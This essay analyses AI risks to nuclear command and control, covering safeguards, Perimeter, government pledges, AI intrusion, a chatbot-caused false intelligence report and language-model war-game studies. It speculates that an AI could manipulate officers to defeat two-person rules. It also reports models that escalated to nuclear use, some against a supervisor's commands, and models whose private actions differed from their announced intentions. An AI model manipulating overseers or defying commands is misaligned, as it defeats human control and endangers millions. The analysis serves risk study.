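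A state can remove a safeguard on its own nuclear weapons, for example by letting a computer take over an officer's role. An outsider can also defeat a safeguard that the state still relies on. Whether states will automate depends mainly on what their leaders want. There is much less public evidence on whether an intruder could cause a launch, because that depends on engineering that governments keep secret.

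### From a computer error to a launch

Many computer errors would start in the warning system, which already relies heavily on automation. The usual protection is to check satellite data against ground radar data. The two systems work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to produce the same false alarm in both.

People also judge whether an alarm is real. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*), but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

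Even if everyone believes an alarm, someone with the political authority to order a launch must give the order and prove their identity. An American president proves their identity with a code printed on a card. Officers at a command post then send the missile crews a short coded message, which the crews authenticate by comparing it with codes they keep under lock. A program that imitated the president's voice perfectly would still lack the codes.

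The crews are a barrier too. In an American missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and a second pair in another centre normally has to do the same. Firing a submarine's missiles takes several people and information contained in the launch order. American nuclear bombs also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which prevent a nuclear explosion unless someone enters the right code.

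Launch orders travel over dedicated military links, separate from the public internet. For a long time, the equipment's age gave some extra protection. One American system for sending these orders dates from 1968 and used floppy disks until 2019.

Several barriers are much stronger than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unauthorised launch requires three barriers to fail in the same year, and that each has a one-in-100 chance of failing that year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a launch is one in a million. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a single cause, such as a flaw in shared software, disables all three, a launch becomes about a thousand times more likely. AI could be such a shared cause if a military used one model to check sensor data, route messages and monitor its own networks.

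As another precaution, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime after the Cold War, but this protects less than it seems to. Each could reportedly restore its wartime targets in 10 seconds, as Horowitz and colleagues explain, and a Russian missile launched without a flight plan, such as by accident, would automatically return to its wartime target in the United States.

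Most of these barriers only check whether an order is genuine, and nobody in the American system has the legal right to veto a genuine order.

### The United States, Russia and China

The American system gives one person the authority to launch but requires many people to carry out the order. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase connected to the command network, but it is unclear from outside whether the president needs the agreement of the other two. The General Staff can reportedly send launch commands to missiles without going through local crews. That protects against crews disobeying or being killed in an attack, but it leaves fewer people able to question a false order.

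In China, launch authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission. For decades the strongest safeguard was that China kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so no computer error could have fired them. This protection is weakening as China puts more of its force into silos and submarines that can fire quickly. The arsenal is also on course to reach around 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). As more of those warheads stand ready on missiles, China will have to rely more on codes, crews and software, as the United States and Russia already do.

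### Perimeter

With Perimeter, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state is known to have come to automating a nuclear launch. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct how the system worked from interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. In a crisis, someone would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
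3. If they found one, the system would check whether it still had a link to the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, which accounts put at anything from about 15 minutes to an hour, the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers would launch special rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

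The machine therefore determined who had the authority to fire, but people still had to use that authority. Petrov had superiors to report to and could wait for more information, whereas the officers in the bunker might have known little more than that the system had detected explosions and Moscow was silent. To refuse, they would have had to trust their own doubts over a machine built for exactly this situation. They were a real barrier, but probably a weaker one than a full chain of command.

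Accounts of the system conflict. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union investigated and possibly developed a dead hand but never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but didn't make clear how much of it was automatic. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, cites Russian media accounts that Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI.

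According to former officers, Perimeter was meant mainly to calm Soviet leaders, which may explain why the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about it. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to respond to an ambiguous warning by firing the missiles before they could be destroyed. Automation could therefore make leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm, while adding the risk that an error in the automated system causes a launch. Nobody outside Russia has the data to say which effect was larger.

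### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty. It has no inspections or penalties, and a later leader could abandon it without breaking any law. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries can still use AI to detect an attack, assess it and draw up possible responses. Perimeter would arguably have complied, since officers took the last step.

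American law contains a similar rule. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Singer cites, calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. It applies only to the United States, and Congress can change it.

Britain and France have made a broader pledge to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" seems to cover warning and intelligence as well as launch. But a government could claim to meet this standard by having an officer read a program's output. Russia has made no comparable pledge.

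The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025), which quotes both of these pledges. It demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which AI systems could not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. Those states could choose whether to tell other countries how they carry out the policies.

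The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed it or abstained. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, so China must have abstained. None of the four countries whose pledges appear in the text voted for it.

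Nuclear weapons seem to be the obstacle for many other states too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a more general resolution on military AI passed in committee that November by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The nuclear resolution passed in committee by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly put the nuclear question on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026, but another vote would have no more legal force than the one in 2025. Mennesson and Harjani value the resolution mainly as a basis for continued talks.

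These promises still allow many uses of AI. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the mission of US Strategic Command, where they help analyse large streams of data. That statement is consistent with the Biden–Xi commitment. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the speed of such systems may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it.

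Kimball wants the major nuclear states to commit formally to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether a program inside a command centre is set up to act without an officer's approval.

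### Would a state want to remove the human?

Singer's argument that leaders will keep this decision for themselves is strongest for leaders who feel secure. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most willing to automate to be those that doubt they could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Such states may see a machine that sometimes makes mistakes as less dangerous than a force that an enemy could destroy before anyone gave an order. China has worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, and it has invested in AI to help its forces detect an attack sooner. This automates warning rather than launch, but it shows how a government that fears losing its arsenal can become more willing to take risks.

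American calls for an AI version of Dead Hand rest on a similar fear. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons could leave the president too little time to respond. Klare reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and otherwise strongly supported military AI, answered, "No. We do not." The United States has less need for such a system than almost any other nuclear state because so many of its missiles are on submarines.

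A government might also automate its nuclear forces because it fears a coup and wants to rely on only a few trusted people to control them. Crews can refuse an order, which a ruler may regard as a weakness.

Automation can also remove the crew without reducing the leader's authority. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A president could keep sole control over the order to send it out, but it would have no crew to question the order or notice that something had gone wrong. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an intruder could take over an uncrewed vehicle of this kind, or that its operators could lose control of it.

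A government might also automate nuclear launch to frighten its opponents. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning, because the other driver can see that their opponent can no longer swerve. Threatening a nuclear power with nuclear weapons is normally hard to do convincingly, since carrying out the threat would invite destruction, but a computer would not take that into account unless someone had programmed it to.

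*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the study behind the August article, tested whether such a threat would work on British people. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

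The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat, at 20 per cent against 10.9 per cent. Between 42 and 47 per cent of each group still supported using missiles or aircraft.

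Some of the wording may have exaggerated the effect. The automated version included a sentence emphasizing that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out that sentence and its counterpart in the other version. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

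In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. The MPs were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Yet they estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and they did not think automation made an accident significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or thought a machine would give them a better excuse for retreating.

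In the August article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their results as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first experiment clearly found both effects. The results still give some reason to think that a reckless government could gain from automation. The MPs' answers are the most worrying because MPs are closest to the people who would decide.

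The study does not show that such a government would take the risk. Participants knew for certain that the system was switched on, whereas a real leader would have to convince an enemy of it. That is hard to do with software, so the leader might give up control and be unable to prove it. The same difficulty makes bluffing attractive, because a government could announce an automated system, keep a person in charge and perhaps get much of the same benefit. Even if the threat worked as well as it did on the MPs, a nine-point shift is a small benefit compared with the risk that a faulty sensor starts a nuclear war.

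An automated launch system therefore seems unlikely in any given year, but the chance isn't negligible over a century. This would be most likely during a severe crisis, when a frightened government might switch on a system it had built for emergencies. A false alarm would also be most dangerous then.

### Could an intruder cause a launch?

If no government gave an AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, the AI would have to take it. That seemed less far-fetched after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

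The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can enter some well-defended systems without permission. But Hugging Face serves the public over the internet, so its computers have to accept traffic from strangers, while launch networks are meant to carry messages between a few known points over dedicated links. Even an intruder who got into a launch network would need valid codes to issue an order that crews would obey, and in most cases several people would have to act on it.

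The cryptographic discovery is harder to assess because the companies have not said which algorithms are affected. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. A mathematical weakness can make encryption easier to break without making it practical to do so, and encryption is only one of the barriers. Some of the codes that identify a president or confirm an order are secrets that officials print and distribute in advance, so an intruder could not work them out mathematically. Military networks do use encryption, however. Three days earlier, according to The Record, the National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards.

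The two events also don't show that launch systems are secure. A government would be unlikely to publish a serious flaw in its own system, and outside researchers cannot test these networks as they would test a bank's. Klare argues that sophisticated adversaries will always be able to hack nuclear command systems, however much states spend on protecting them. That may be true of some part of the system but not of the part that fires missiles.

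The American nuclear command system is also becoming less isolated. A 2018 Pentagon review found that its last comprehensive update was almost three decades earlier, and Congress's budget office expected modernisation to cost $77 billion over ten years. Better protection against cyberattack is one of the main aims, but new software brings new faults. In 2007 a programming error caused eight F-22 fighter jets to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. The new command system will also share more with conventional forces. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that nuclear command would operate in "significant elements" of the network the Pentagon was building for all its forces, though some nuclear parts would have to stay separate.

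AI can also help defenders. It can search a country's own command system for weaknesses before an enemy finds them, and it may help restore connections in a damaged network. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly governments fix the weaknesses they find, and equipment that has to run without interruption is hard to fix quickly.

An AI may find it easier to manipulate people than to break into networks. The rule that two officers must act together relies on both being unlikely to turn traitor at once. A very capable AI might bribe, threaten or deceive several people at the same time, which would make separate safeguards fail for the same reason. That is a reason to worry more about future systems than about today's. But even successfully manipulating a few officers would not necessarily give the AI an arsenal, because American crews are spread over many sites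 and no single crew controls more than a small part of the force.

Disrupting a command system is easier than using it to launch, because an intruder who only wants to cut a communications link does not need launch codes or a cooperative crew. In the American system, crews that lose contact are supposed to wait for a valid order, so an interruption alone should not cause a launch. But in a system like Perimeter, loss of contact with the leadership is one of the conditions for passing on launch authority. A state that automates its system this way can therefore make an intruder's task much easier, and it would need to trust its networks far more than the United States needs to trust its own.

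## Could AI mislead or rush the people who decide, and could they then stop?

A launch order can pass every check and still be based on a misunderstanding. AI could contribute to such a misunderstanding by misinforming a president or leaving too little time to think. No launch has happened this way, but in the spring of 2026 American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

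### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest during the war with Iran. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

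The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The formatting may have done as much harm as the original error. Officers may well be cautious about an answer they read in a chatbot, but this one looked like any other finished intelligence report.

Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was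 carrying.

That last remark is one person's judgement, and earlier incidents suggest that a boarding would more likely have led to a diplomatic crisis. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane. China protested angrily each time but did not go to war. The Belgrade bombing is the strongest evidence of the three, because false intelligence there led to deaths.

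China is much stronger now, and a boarding party might have met armed resistance. Even so, Biddle's claim that the incident could have led to extinction depends on a long series of further failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boarding had a one-in-ten chance of leading to shooting between American and Chinese forces, the shooting a one-in-20 chance of growing into a war, the war a one-in-20 chance of going nuclear, and nuclear use a one-in-ten chance of becoming an all-out exchange. The chance of an all-out exchange from this one mistake would then be one in 40,000.

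A risk of that size matters mainly if the mistake is common. A hundred such incidents a year would bring the annual chance to about one in 400. Nobody outside the military knows how often AI errors get this far, and its use of AI is spreading quickly. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a Pentagon memo about putting leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". According to CNN, different parts of the government use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

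The incident also shows that having a human in the loop can guarantee little. People wrote the query, circulated the report and planned the operation, so no machine acted without approval. Singer notes that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. But distrust of AI protects people only when they know that AI is the source, and the report's readers apparently did not know.

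People also caught the error. They had time to go back to the underlying intelligence because a cargo ship takes days to reach its destination, but officers judging a missile warning have far less time.

### Blind spots, spirals and overload

Slovic and Lin, who argued that present AI is enough to start a nuclear war, write that cognitive blind spots, faster spirals of action and reaction, and information overload could affect leaders even if no single report is as wrong as the one about the ship.

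People have these blind spots even without AI. Slovic, a psychologist, is known for research on why people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues found that people valued saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 more than saving the same number in a camp of 250,000. A leader might similarly feel little difference between 10 million deaths and 20 million. People also tend to prefer the option that is easiest to defend, which in a crisis is usually the one that appears to protect national security. An AI briefing could encourage both tendencies even if every figure were accurate, for example by listing expected deaths beside enemy missiles destroyed in a table.

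Escalation spirals become faster when each side uses AI to detect the other's moves and prepare a response. Singer cites a military analysis of the war with Iran that called its rapid cycle of finding, striking and checking targets a "90-second war", repeated over months. Each response may be reasonable by itself, but diplomats cannot clear up a misunderstanding in 90 seconds, so several more rounds of strikes may follow before either government learns what the other intended.

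Overload can make things worse even if AI makes fewer mistakes per report than people do. Suppose a staff receives ten reports a day and one in 50 is wrong, so it gets a false report about every five days. If AI raises the number of reports to 1,000 a day and cuts the error rate to one in 200, the staff gets five false reports a day and has far less time to check each report. It will be tempted to use AI for the checking too, which may help if the checking system doesn't share the weaknesses of the system that wrote the reports.

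These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Slovic's experiments tested ordinary people making hypothetical choices, and nobody has measured how AI briefings affect a head of state during a nuclear crisis. The ship incident gives some support to the worry about unchecked reports, but China never had to respond, so there was no spiral.

### What language models do in war games

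Researchers have much more data on how AI behaves when it makes the decisions itself, mostly from war games played by large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the models could choose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. In the prompts, the researchers gave each country goals and a history and told the models that their actions would have real-world effects. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three starting scenarios: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

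All five models showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even from the neutral opening. They tended to build up arms, escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. They report that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models. Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

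Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London study behind the headlines of February 2026, used a longer and more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

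At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, which is where the 95 per cent figure comes from. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and this caused the other two wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and several tactical strikes in the other. Only the side responsible learned that its move had been an accident, so the opponent had to guess whether it was deliberate.

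GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with a deadline. A military that had tested it only without deadlines might have judged it a cautious adviser.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the prompt described the danger. They put the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each and collected 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most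 often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

That figure can't be compared directly with Payne's 95 per cent, because it is a rate per choice and Payne's is a rate per game. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. A low chance of bad advice on any one occasion can therefore become a high chance over a long crisis.

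Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a random order, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike made three models more likely to choose nuclear options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same game in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

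None of this shows that people would do better. The most direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. According to Payne, the models also adjusted little to different kinds of opponent. But the game offered no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. Cold War crisis games give some reason to think they are, since the American officials who played them were often very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

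According to Rivera and colleagues, Emery found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery suggests that abstract simulations keep players from feeling how serious their decisions are. If so, an AI that reduced a crisis to a neat display of options might make its users more willing to escalate, whatever it advised.

### Why a game may not predict advice

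Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for little until one side had used a nuclear weapon, after which they counted in full. A model trying to win therefore had a reason to make the first tactical strike. A real leader would also have to think about fallout, allies and their own family, none of which affected the score.

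The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told both sides that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, so the result may show mainly that it accepted the premise. Payne also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, which makes it hard to tell a model's own tendencies from its portrayal of the role.

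*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* used even cruder incentives. Only one of its two fictional countries had nuclear weapons, and launching them destroyed the opponent and won the game. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. This is a good reason to doubt that models would recommend real nuclear strikes so freely. It is also mildly alarming, because military planners often present real questions as exercises, and a model may fail to distinguish the two.

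Payne acknowledges several of these limits: there were only 21 games, newer systems have since replaced the models, and nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The studies are more useful as warnings about AI that advises the people who decide. Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials may come to follow an AI's recommendations with so little thought that the AI effectively makes the decisions.

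An AI adviser can also do harm by leaving options out. Payne's models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but never chose one in 21 games. In a real crisis, leaders mostly choose from options their staff have prepared. If the staff used AI to draw up the list and the AI never suggested a concession, a president might not notice that one was missing.

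### Could AI make leaders less likely to launch?

AI could also help prevent a nuclear war. Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that it could help people "understand escalation pathways", although a responsible government cannot let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Staff could use a model to simulate thousands of crises in advance and look for moves an opponent might misread. During a crisis, AI could compare satellite and radar data faster than a person can, recognise a known fault and translate a rival's message within seconds. If it identified a false alarm in one minute instead of five, the president would have more time to think, or might never need to hear of the alarm.

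Better warning would bring a problem of its own, however. What a leader needs to know is how probable an attack is, given that the alarm has sounded. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

**P(attack | alarm) = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)**

Here *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day before anyone sees the alarm, *d* is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* is the chance of an alarm on a day without an attack. Suppose *d* is 99 per cent and *f* is one in 1,000. In a quiet period, when the chance of attack on any day is one in a million, an alarm has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being real, so an officer can be fairly confident that it is false. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real.

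Suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer. An alarm during the crisis would then have about a 91 per cent chance of signalling a real attack. This is an improvement, but leaders would find each remaining false alarm much harder to dismiss. If they became more than ten times as likely to launch on each one, the overall risk of a mistaken launch would rise. Their willingness to launch is unlikely to increase that much if it was already fairly high, but it quite possibly could if they had ignored nearly every alarm before.

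The benefit therefore depends partly on whether officers understand how the new system fails. They have had decades to learn the faults of satellites and radars, but will have less experience with AI, and an enemy may be trying to feed it false data. AI could still reduce the overall danger, especially if militaries use it to question alarms and slow decisions down, but at present they seem more interested in speed. Fujimoto and Benz write that the Pentagon is building a network for all its forces, which nuclear command will partly share, and wants AI to help commanders make sense of information faster in that network.

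### The minutes before a decision

False information is most dangerous when nobody has time to correct it. If Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States, satellites would probably detect them within the first minute or two of the half-hour flight. Officers would need a few minutes to assess the signal and arrange a call with the president, and ground radars might not confirm it until about ten minutes after the launch. An order to fire back would then have to reach the crews in time for American missiles to leave their silos before the warheads landed. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 or 15 minutes, which could leave almost no time for a decision.

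Launch on warning means firing before the incoming missiles land, so this short flight limits how long leaders have to decide. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos at known locations, and an attack could destroy most of them. To keep the option of using them, the president would have to decide before anyone knows for certain that the attack is real. Russia is thought to keep a similar option, and the Pentagon believes that China is developing one.

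A government with submarines hidden at sea doesn't have to accept this deadline. It can wait until the first explosion, or several hours longer, and still retaliate with enormous force. An American president who refused to launch on warning might lose the silo missiles but would keep the submarines. Waiting is much harder for a government that doubts its submarines would survive, or that has none. AI that made hidden forces easier to find would add to that doubt.

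The pressure is also partly psychological. Officers practise getting an order out in time during drills, so deciding before the deadline comes to seem normal. An AI system designed to help them meet the deadline could reinforce that habit, even though letting the deadline pass might be the wisest choice.

### People who stopped

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who dismissed the satellite alarm of September 1983, had several reasons to doubt it. The system had reported only five missiles, and he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with so few when it had more than a thousand. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He could not be certain when he made his report, but the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered it.

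The false alarm came at a dangerous time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared an American surprise attack. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, more senior officers would still have examined his report, and the leadership would have had to give an order. His decision probably removed a serious risk of war, but war would not necessarily have followed if he had judged differently.

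Petrov did not trust the warning system's stated confidence because he knew what an American first strike ought to look like, which the system's data did not include. A modern AI model could well include that knowledge and raise the same doubt. It could also produce a fluent explanation of why an enemy might begin with just five missiles, and a tired officer might find that harder to reject than a flashing screen.

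American officers also had a false alarm, in November 1979, when screens at their air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Crews prepared for war and fighter aircraft took off. The officers then checked the original data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and found that material from a training exercise had got into the live system. As with the report on the Chinese ship, the false information came in a form that people were used to trusting, and they caught the error by checking the underlying evidence.

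Leaders have also stopped crises that had already turned violent. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot. American officials had expected to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. Kennedy held off, his brother met the Soviet ambassador that evening, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his nuclear missiles from Cuba. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in 1999 and 2025, and they stopped each time without using them. In 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, although India took two days to admit the mistake publicly.

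These cases are good evidence that escalation is not automatic, but weaker evidence that people will always stop in time. Payne raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since the world has only seen crises that ended without a nuclear war, and some may have ended that way by luck. Suppose someone counts 20 serious crises since 1945 in which a nuclear power might have used its weapons, and none in which it did. Even if each crisis had carried a 14 per cent chance of nuclear use, the world would have had about a one-in-20 chance of getting through all 20 safely. The record therefore rules out a very high risk per crisis, but the risk could still be high enough to worry about.

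In most of these cases, the leaders also had time to think. Kennedy had nearly two weeks. Petrov had only minutes, but he was judging an alarm and did not have to answer an attack. The stronger argument about AI is that future leaders may be just as sensible but have too little time to think.

### After a launch

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. Test missiles carry devices that let engineers destroy them in flight, but as far as is publicly known, missiles on active duty do not, because an enemy who learned the signal could use it to stop a whole attack. Bomber crews can turn back on the way to their targets. The United States has a few dozen interceptors meant to stop a small attack by long-range missiles. They might stop a single missile launched by mistake, but there are too few to stop the hundreds that Russia could fire.

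An accidental launch might not lead to a wider war. The government that fired the missile would have up to half an hour to warn the target country, which could choose not to retaliate, terrible as the strike would be. The target would have to believe the launch was an accident, which would be easier if it saw one missile rather than a hundred, and much harder if AI-generated messages had already deceived both sides during the crisis. Governments can now communicate faster than they could in October 1962, when one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in translation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct hotline the following year.

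To stop a war after several nuclear strikes, each side would need someone alive who had the authority to end it and could reach both the other side and their own forces. Early strikes could kill political leaders, destroy command posts or damage electronics over a wide area. Submarines are hard to contact even in peacetime. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo lost touch with Moscow while American ships dropped small warning charges around it. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

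Whether lost communications help to stop a war or to continue it depends on the rules each state has made beforehand. Silence from the leadership was one of the triggers for the Soviet Perimeter system, but it leaves American crews waiting for an order. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the instruction may be not to retaliate.

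There is almost no direct evidence on whether leaders would stop after both sides had used nuclear weapons, because this has never happened. The Second World War ended within a week of the bombing of Nagasaki, but only the United States had the bomb. War games give some reason to doubt that leaders would stop. In Payne's tournament, opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves, and after only 18 per cent of those that involved actual nuclear use. Human players have also failed to stop. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon game that involved senior officials, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out war, with at least half a billion simulated deaths according to the political scientist Paul Bracken. But Payne's scoring discouraged restraint, and real leaders who had just seen a city destroyed might be far more frightened, or far angrier, than players who know that they will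 go home afterwards.

A missile in flight therefore literally "cannot be halted". The same may be nearly true of the first exchange in a war fought under launch on warning, because the second side could launch its missiles before the first side's had landed. But it hasn't been established that nuclear war as a whole cannot be halted. After a limited exchange, most of a large arsenal would remain unlaunched, and people could still decide not to order its use.

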